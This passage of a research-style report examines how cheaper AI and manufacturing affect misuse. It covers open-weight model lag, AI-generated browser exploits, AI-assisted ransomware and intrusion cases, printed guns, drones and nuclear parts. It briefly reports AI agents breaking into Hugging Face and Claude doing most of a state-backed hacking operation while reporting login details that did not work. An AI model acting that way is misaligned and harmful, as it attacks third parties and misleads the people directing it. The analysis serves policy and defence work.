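Those are prices for running a model that somebody else has trained. Training one to a given standard gets cheaper too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. To compare models across several years, they combined around 40 benchmarks of differing difficulty into one scale, much as chess ratings allow comparisons between players who have never met. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the number of operations *F* used to train it:

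*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra computation, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the computation needed for a fixed *C* falls each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The weak point is *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Two families imply a yearly gain of four- or fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. Once statistical error is included, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range from no gain to fiftyfold.

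Newer estimates are higher but no more certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, reaches the figure in its title by fitting a separate trend at each level of capability and averaging the trends with subjective weights. If a training run costs $100 million today and hardware prices don't change, the same result in three years would cost $12.5 million at the bottom of Epoch's range and $800 at the top, and neither figure is reliable enough to plan around.

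Small groups may also gain less than these averages imply. Epoch suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data, some of which developers generate with already strong models. Some improvements also work better at larger scale. In one experiment Epoch describes, replacing an older kind of network with a transformer cut the computation needed 6-fold in a very small training run and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. A group with a tiny budget would miss most of that reduction. But hardly anyone planning misuse would train a model from scratch, so training costs matter mainly because they determine how many companies can afford to produce the next open-weight model.

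### Why the frontier gets dearer

The cost of getting the best available results from AI models has been rising, even as the cost of matching earlier results falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The exact rate is uncertain because each benchmark had only a handful of record-setting models. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times more of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

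Some of the apparent progress also comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond rose about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on mathematics and software.

Epoch AI uses a hypothetical example to show how the two trends fit together. Suppose it costs $50,000 to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model with the first AI able to do it. If the price falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A government or a large company can buy the result at once, while a hobbyist has to wait for the access effect. By then the large buyer has usually moved on to something harder, and its bill may not have fallen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the list-price value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about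 every month.

### How far open-weight models lag

A low price doesn't help much if the seller refuses the buyer's requests, so it also matters how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimates this lag from its combined index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, runs its own set of benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open models took to match particular closed ones.

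| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and closed models, combined index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on work by AI agents | 4.8 and 6 months |

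The estimates differ partly because developers can train on tasks that resemble published test questions. In 2026, open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions. The longer estimate is probably the better guide to how open models handle unfamiliar problems.

How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the subject. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and a similar lag in cyber capability.

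The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks whenever a strong open model appears and grows again with the next closed release. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely watched ranking and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. Cloutier and colleagues also scored K3 higher than Anthropic's newer Fable 5, but still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to better products built around Fable, but largely to the gap between benchmarks and real tasks.

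Even a well-measured average lag leaves out new closed models that no open model has matched yet, because an evaluator can measure a lag only after an open model catches up. Individual scores are also imprecise. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, released three days apart in April 2026, have central scores almost seven points apart, but their error ranges overlap slightly.

With those reservations, anyone preparing defences should expect to have roughly four to ten months before a dangerous capability reaches an open-weight model. That is close to the six months assumed in the earlier example.

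### What one graphics card can run

Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared models that could run on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card it priced at under $2,500, with the best models of any size. On four measures of performance, the smaller models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a model with 32 billion parameters that the Korean company LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

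Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the largest open models have become much larger since.

Shrinking a model weakens some abilities more than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for the large model DeepSeek-R1 and for smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on its output. On a mathematics benchmark, the original scored 97%, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84%. On GPQA-Diamond, the same three models scored 72%, 62% and 34%. Epoch also notes that small models often do worse when a task requires recalling many facts. Models that fit on a home computer may therefore be least reliable in specialised technical subjects, which matter for weapons work, although a user can supply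 some of the missing facts by giving the model documents to read.

A person who wants to hide can therefore either run a weaker model at home in complete privacy, or rent enough computing power for the best open model and leave a payment record. The rented option is easy to find. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled through its service for developers at the end of March.

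### How models spread

Paid access is the fastest route, since customers can use a model on the day a company releases it. It is also the easiest to close, because the company can add a safeguard overnight or withdraw the model.

Developers lose that control when they publish the weights. A set of weights is a file, and the software that runs it doesn't need to contact the developer. Removing the original download leaves other people's copies intact, and anyone who has a copy can upload it again. A developer who later discovers a dangerous capability can publish a safer version or change the licence, but someone who wants the capability will keep the old file. Hosted models do disappear, and Gundlach and colleagues saw some prices rise because cheap hosts had stopped offering older models. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, so the abilities of today's best open-weight model will remain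 available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

A company can also lose some of its lead without releasing any weights. Another developer can train its own model on large numbers of a strong model's answers, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. According to Epoch, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens that way, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer approach the frontier with several times less computation. It doubts that distillation fully makes up for having ten times less computation, because a model also needs extensive practice by trial and error to become good at reasoning.

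Copying links the other two routes. As long as a company sells a model's answers, a competitor can use them to build a similar model and publish its weights, even if the first company opposes open release. Limiting the strongest models to selected customers would slow this down.

The lag also depends on the choices of a few companies. Epoch describes Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, switching to an open release after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed models. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow quickly, but the weights already published would stay in circulation.

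### Cheap answers and finished projects

All these records measure the cost of getting answers to test questions. A model that scores 75% gets a quarter of the questions wrong, whether the test costs $1,000 or $1. A lower price lets the user ask again or pay a second model to check the first, but it saves little when the user has to make something to test an answer.

Even for software, the price records are weakest for the test most like a finished job. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair a real program. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 suitable prices for it, and the interval around their estimate is wide enough to include no fall in price. Better evidence on finished software has to come from what people have used these models to build and break.

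Epoch's furniture test, which uses 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture, comes closer to physical work. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. A model that reasons well about a photograph could help a beginner see why an attempt went wrong, but the beginner still has to get the parts and assemble them.

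## Cheaper software and its use in cyberattacks

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey showing that more than 70% of software developers used AI every day by 2026. Ordinary software development is therefore a good place to see whether easily generated answers turn into finished work.

### More code than finished software

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company paid for the tools without limit and measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other developers review before accepting. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

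The doubling took ten months. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using the tools, then kept rising with use. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. It is less clear how much of the rise is due to AI, since the tools weren't assigned at random. The main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods give gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

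Much of the burden moved to code reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled twice as many. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, which is a rough sign that quality held up.

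*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding assistants that edit code alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers with these tools started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. App stores received more new apps, with no matching rise in downloads. Comparing 180% with 30% may be slightly unfair, because the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, which cannot publish software themselves. But the 30% rise in releases is still far smaller than the 140% gain in coding activity without those agents.

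Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, people need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A standard formula for output *Y*, with AI effort *A* and human effort *H*, shows what 0.25 implies:

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

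The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, and the equal weights are invented. When *A* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. If *A* rises to 2.8, a 180% increase, and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to only 1.24. *Y* never exceeds 1.26, however large *A* becomes. Under these assumptions, unlimited free coding would increase finished output by only about a quarter unless people also did more of the remaining work or delegated it.

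An attacker can skip some of the work a software company has to do, such as maintaining a program for years and persuading people to use it, because the attacker may need the program to work only once. Estimates based on ordinary software could therefore understate how much AI helps attackers.

### The price of a working attack

Many attacks begin with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers never intended. An exploit is software that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Developers of the Firefox browser publish fixes in its public code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can learn about a flaw from its fix during that interval, which security researchers call the patch gap.

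Exploiting the patch gap used to take a specialist. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked in an offline test environment without human input, and its exploits could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

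*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that each exploit took between 12 and 48 hours. Each also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, apparently the same one every time. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The six successes are therefore not fully independent, and an earlier fix would have broken all six exploits. Epoch's researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome, and failed. Bogaart and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger model could change that. For now, the $1,000 figure applies only to attacking one browser during one six-week period, and it excludes the work of the researchers who built the test environment.

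Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 produced a much lower figure. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a smaller version of the model combining two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, $20.40 and 20 minutes of a security researcher's attention. A novice might not have known how to help. On harder problems from part of Chrome, the full model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open release look dangerous, but Epoch's Firefox result supports the same conclusion.

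The change in who can do this work may matter more than the price. Many professional programmers could not turn a fix into an exploit at all. The task had long depended on reverse engineering, the scarce skill of working out how a program functions by taking it apart. Anthropic says that this bottleneck "has largely fallen away" with frontier models. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes (44%) and from 8 of 21 Windows fixes (38%) for which it had no source code.

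### How far open models lag on cyber tasks

Mythos Preview is closed, so defenders need to know how soon a similar model will be available for download. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates the lag between open and closed models from a cybersecurity version of Epoch's combined index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, bases its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* on GLM-5.2, the model that preceded GLM-5.3. The research firm Lyptus provides a third estimate, and The Decoder summarises its work in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

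| Estimate | Test | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's figure looks longer than most of AISI's because the two organisations measure the lag differently. AISI measures the time between two models' releases, while Epoch counts back from October 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). Measured to GLM-5.3's release in August, the lag is four to five months, well within AISI's range. Some of the scores behind the index are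 based on only a few tests.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since come close on some tests, but Mythos Preview still scores five points higher on Epoch's index, where newer closed models have reached 171.

Lyptus measures the length of task that a model can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 5.7 months. The best open models lag the best closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so they can manage tasks about half as long. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

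An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. When Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. If open models respond similarly, a patient user could gain more from using more tokens than from waiting for the next release. Long runs are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run against a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it tested.

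Those long runs test a whole sequence of steps, so they are the closest of these measurements to a complete attack. One simulated company network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then got no further. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of the long task. The simulations start with the attacker already inside the network, and they include no staff watching for intruders and no tools to stop them.

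### What attackers have achieved

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes two real cases of cybercrime. In one, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In the other, someone used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have built the main components without Claude.

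Anthropic considered the criminal in the first case sophisticated, so that case is evidence that AI lets one person do a team's work. The ransomware seller is better evidence that AI lets people without the skills take up cybercrime. The thefts happened and the ransomware went on sale, but this does not establish that any victim paid a ransom or that any buyer carried out a successful attack.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded with a few. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in at a few decision points, but Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work. A state already has skilled hackers, so this operation mostly illustrates the performance effect, in which an actor who could already attack gets more done.

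Interest in hacking with open-weight models is better documented than success at it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen users of Russian-language forums discussing GLM-5.2 as a hacking tool. Such discussion doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack, but attacks with privately run models would rarely appear in reports like Anthropic's. GLM-5.2 matches Claude models released after both of Anthropic's reports on AISI's tests, so criminals can now download a model at least as good at hacking as those used in the cases Anthropic reported.

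### The race to install a fix

Defenders have used the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities. In two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed at that level in all of 2025. The next round, with Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

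The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can repair flaws and get the repairs to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). Suppose, using invented figures, that users install an update 14 days after the fix becomes public and that a specialist needs three weeks to build an exploit. The specialist would finish too late, but an attacker whose model took two days, as in the slowest of Epoch's Firefox runs, would have 12 days to use the exploit. Finding bugs faster does not shorten that period, and may give attackers more material, since every published fix also helps them find the flaw it repairs.

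iXBT reports that Epoch urges developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing several at once when an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after an update because some users are slow to install it. The code itself is public, however. Browsers are among the easier programs to update. Bogaart and colleagues point out that phone operating systems and router firmware also have patch gaps, and many people never think about updating a router.

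Whether open-weight models favour attack or defence is disputed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the site's staff tried to analyse the records of the attack with hosted models. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Willison recounts that the staff then successfully used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the opposing view of a critic, Papadatos, that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The evidence so far suggests that Delangue is right about some defenders and Papadatos about others. Mozilla can absorb hundreds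 of fixes in a month, but a hospital with old equipment and few technical staff has to wait for suppliers to send fixes and then find time to install them.

A longer-term defence is to prove that a program lacks certain flaws, so that nobody has to find and repair them later. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof about the program and a computer checks every step. This used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checked security proofs for 123 software libraries, though these cover selected security properties, while the seL4 proof covered the kernel's full intended behaviour. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI-written proofs could eventually end the race to patch. Galois sells verification, so it has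 a commercial interest in this claim, and old devices will keep running unverified code for years. But proofs are an unusually good task for AI because a wrong one fails the check.

### From software to physical weapons

The cyber evidence supports both the cost step and the access step. Some exploits that once needed a specialist now cost between $20 and $1,000, and a model that can build them is free to download. The evidence also weakens the argument that AI can supply only textbook facts, not tacit knowledge. Reverse engineering was a skill that people acquired over years of practice, and models can now do much of it.

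A beginner can test an exploit by running it on their own computer, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that beginners cannot tell flawed instructions from good ones has little force here. The model can also run the test itself, thousands of times, unsupervised. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. If each attempt cost $20, a figure invented for illustration, one success would cost about $164 on average. If each attempt instead took a month of laboratory work and a batch of controlled material, one success would take about eight months and eight batches on average, and the beginner might have no safe way to find out which attempt had worked.

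Easy checking probably also helped the models become good at hacking, because developers can train them on millions of programming problems that a computer marks automatically. Most physical work has no comparable automatic check. AISI says readers should draw no conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so a four-month lag in hacking can't be used to estimate the lag in, for example, advice on laboratory work.

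Weapons projects use software for design, simulation and controlling machines, and that software should get cheaper much as other software has. A group building a physical weapon might then resemble the company that He and colleagues studied, producing designs faster than its workshop or laboratory staff could test them.

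## Cheaper manufacturing: guns, drones, nuclear parts and synthetic DNA

A 3D printer might clear some of that workshop's backlog. How much it helps depends on what the part is made of and what it has to withstand. This section covers printed guns, cheap drones, nuclear parts and synthetic DNA, roughly from the least technically demanding to the most.

### Printed guns

The first 3D-printed gun, a plastic pistol, appeared in 2013, and its American designers published the files. Later designs are much better. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, a study of media and police reports, found that some perform almost as well as conventional guns, and that entry-level equipment is enough to make one that works. It collected 186 cases from the start of 2021 to August 2023, mostly in Oceania, Europe and North America. In *Inside Brazil's 3D-Printed Gun Supply Chain*, da Silva (2026), a former police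 investigator in São Paulo, reports that one Brazilian design cost an estimated $115 to $155 to build. Making a gun therefore now takes so much less money, equipment and machining skill that one person can do it at home.

Police are finding more printed guns. WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) gives figures from Everytown for Gun Safety, an American advocacy group, for 20 cities that had counted printed guns for five years. Those cities recovered 32 at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, a rise of almost 80% a year. Everytown says 28 cities now collect such data, but the rise can't come from more cities keeping count, because the figures cover the same 20 throughout. Officers may have become better at recognising printed guns, though.

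Many of the larger numbers are for "ghost guns", a broader category that covers any privately made gun without a serial number, including guns assembled from kits of factory-made parts. The US Justice Department reports that police recovered 92,702 suspected ghost guns between 2017 and 2023, with the yearly figure rising from 1,629 to 27,490. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the ghost guns police first identified typically came from kits. Most of the rise may therefore have little to do with 3D printers.

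Even with kits included, privately made guns are a small share of the guns that American authorities trace or seize. They made up 5.4% of the guns traced in 2023, according to *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (Weingarten, 2025), which a gun-rights group published. New York police had seized 199 ghost guns in 2026 by 10 August, about 6% of their gun seizures (Kriegstein, 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*). In Massachusetts the share for 2025 was at least 8% (Wade, 2026, *Mass. police seized nearly 200 ghost guns in 2025*). Only some of the guns in each figure were printed.

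Ghost gun seizures in New York also fell for a while, from 304 by the same date in 2024 to 168 in 2025. Police credit enforcement, lawsuits against manufacturers and retailers, and laws against shipping ghost guns into the city, but say seizures of printed guns are still rising. This makes sense, because the city can sue a kit's seller, but a design file, like an open-weight model, can keep circulating for free after its creator stops distributing it.

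### Who prints guns, and who doesn't bother

Printing is most useful to people who can't easily get a gun any other way, and it helps very little where a factory-made pistol is easy to buy. David Pucino, the legal director of an American gun-control group, told NPR that printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. New York City, for example, recovered 33 at crime scenes in 2023 and 123 in 2024.

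Organised groups usually have an alternative to printing guns. ICCT (2024), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, found that jihadist and separatist groups in Europe tend to buy firearms on the illicit market through criminal contacts. Da Silva cites a dataset of 225 incidents involving printed guns between 2013 and July 2024, of which 145 involved ordinary crime and 35 involved terrorism. Most of the people involved acted alone. Brazil's two largest criminal organisations still depend on diverted and trafficked factory-made weapons, and da Silva found little direct evidence that either uses printed ones.

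The ordinary supply of illegal guns is far larger than the supply of printed ones. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) says that 11 member states reported seizing 55,613 illicit firearms in 2023, and that the Western Balkans remain the main source of illegal guns from conflict zones. The Commission draws no trend from such totals because reporting is too patchy, but it expects printing to add to the number of illegal guns. Police seized more than 2,800 illegal firearms in a two-week operation across Europe and Asia, according to Interpol's *Over 2,800 illegal firearms and 40,000 pieces of ammunition seized* (2026), and weapons left over from conflicts were the main concern.

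Britain is a good test because its strict gun laws give criminals a strong reason to print guns. The government doesn't record offences with printed guns separately, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) said in *Firearms*, a written answer to Parliament. Firearms offences as a whole fell by 16% in the year to June 2025, to 5,053. The National Crime Agency judged in its *National Strategic Assessment* (2026) that the overall threat from firearms didn't change in 2025. British police worry most about converted blank-firing pistols. According to a 2024 assessment quoted by the national police chiefs' body, the NPCC, these pistols were highly likely to account for most future gun violence.

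Someone who can print a working gun may still buy others. The National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed* (2026) describes a 23-year-old in Bristol who made a printed sub-machine gun, filmed himself firing it and posted it to another criminal. He had also bought 35 blank-firing guns, three antique guns and more than a thousand bullets, and was planning to smuggle in more guns from abroad.

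3D printing has done less to supply ammunition than to supply guns and gun parts. In October 2026 New Zealand police raided a house with five printers. They described the haul as more than 300 firearms, parts and ammunition, but New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) lists only five fully working printed guns and 33 rounds. In the Brazilian cases that da Silva examined, workshops printed the body of a weapon and got the ammunition and some metal parts from outside. Investigators in Rio de Janeiro traced one group through its ammunition purchases, because licensed sellers keep records.

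That suggests the secrecy barrier still works, but da Silva points out that police find the workshops that leave traces, so the known cases may exaggerate how much printers depend on suppliers. Da Silva suggests watching for forensic proof that a Brazilian workshop made the critical metal parts itself. No public source da Silva examined documents such a case yet.

In *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Brockmann and Kelley (2018) predicted much of this. They saw few technical obstacles to printing small arms, but expected printing to have a limited effect because conventional guns were appealing and the market was saturated. Eight years later, printed guns have multiplied but still make up a small share of the market.

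### Cheap drones and the state behind them

Small attack drones are cheap mainly because the makers of phones, toys and cameras had already driven down the cost of the components. In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to spend roughly $2.5 billion that year on about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. That is around $550 per drone.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilot. At $550 per drone, each one that reaches its target therefore costs about $1,400 to $2,800, and many that hit an armoured vehicle don't destroy it. The cost per arrival is still far below the price of a guided anti-tank missile,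 which can exceed $100,000. Watling and Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

Cheap parts don't fully explain that result. Buying 4.5 million drones in a year means receiving more than 12,000 a day. Ukraine has a state budget, factories, schools for pilots, a supply of military explosives, and engineers who change the drones' radios and software as Russia learns to jam them. Cheap parts let a country with a modest defence industry buy precise weapons in bulk. Russia, with more money, then did the same, so both sides got the performance effect.

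Armed groups have benefited too, but the best-known examples were large groups with substantial resources or support. In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State used shop-bought drones to drop small explosives on Iraqi troops around Mosul. At the time it governed cities, ran its own weapons workshops and had people abroad buying supplies for it. The Houthi movement in Yemen has struck at much longer range, using designs and components that UN investigators linked to Iran.

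Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects the next gain to go to smaller groups. Fishman formerly directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and now runs strategy at a company that sells safety services to AI developers, a commercial interest that the article discloses. Fishman argues that armies hesitate to use weapons that choose targets imprecisely, while terrorists care much less. A modest open-weight model running on the drone itself might therefore be good enough for them, and it would replace some of the pilot skill that now helps determine whether a drone hits its target.

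Fishman thinks such attacks are likely within the next few years, but concedes that the fighting in Ukraine and the Levant shows autonomous weapons are still being developed. The article doesn't count attempts, but it gives a reason not to read much into their absence so far. In 2007 Fishman and colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda used social media so little, and three years later it was using them in earnest.

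A lone attacker still needs explosives and practice, and faces jamming at protected targets. But a drone can make a test flight in any empty field, and a crash costs a few hundred dollars. Testing a drone is therefore almost as cheap as testing software, and the cost of testing mattered most for hacking.

### The dispute over printing nuclear parts

*3-D Printing the Bomb* (Volpe and Kroenig, 2015) warned that 3-D printing would make it easier for countries to acquire nuclear weapons and harder for others to notice. Volpe and Kroenig argued that getting the parts is one of the hardest tasks in building a bomb, because buying specialised parts attracts attention and making them requires skilled machinists. With a printer and the right files, they argued, a country could make many of the parts at home, quickly, cheaply and with little skill.

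They argued that printing would lower three of the barriers at once. It would supply equipment, put the machinist's tacit knowledge into a file, and remove the need for the purchases that intelligence agencies use to detect a programme. They also said that this potential had "not yet fully materialized".

Robert Kelley, who had managed plutonium metallurgy research at an American weapons laboratory and later led International Atomic Energy Agency inspections in several countries, replied on engineering grounds in *Is Three-Dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool* (2017). He concluded that in most cases 3D printing gives no advantage to a state or non-state actor trying to build a weapon in secret, and that printing a complete weapon is "not credible in any way".

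An example in Kelley's paper shows why a correct shape is not enough. In the 1990s, Los Alamos printed a complete model of a nuclear warhead in coloured plastic, with removable parts, to show officials what the finished weapon would look like. The model was accurate but could not work as a weapon. A printed part can match its drawing exactly and still have different material properties from a cast, forged or machined part. Owning a printer also doesn't make the special materials easier to get.

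Kelley also considered who would want to use the technology. A state rich enough for a nuclear programme usually has conventional machine tools, and it will probably build only a dozen or so weapons, too few to justify developing a new production method. A terrorist group might want just one, and inventing a new process would add to the work of making it. An enrichment plant, however, needs thousands of identical parts for its gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Kelley thought those numbers made printing worth examining, but expected it to offer at best another way to make non-critical components. He did allow that it could help with a few specific tasks.

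The two sides disagree more about skill than about weapons. Volpe and Kroenig assume that a file can transfer a machinist's know-how to someone who lacks it. European and American specialists discussed this question in Berlin in April 2018, and the Stanley Center's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* summarises their discussion. They agreed that a file and an automated machine capture some tacit knowledge, which people can then send abroad electronically. But they expected printing to change the skills a manufacturer needs, not eliminate them. Someone still has to design the part for printing, prepare the powder, run the machine and finish the printed part. One participant said that developing a single new metal part can take years of research, and getting the same machine to produce the part consistently was also difficult.

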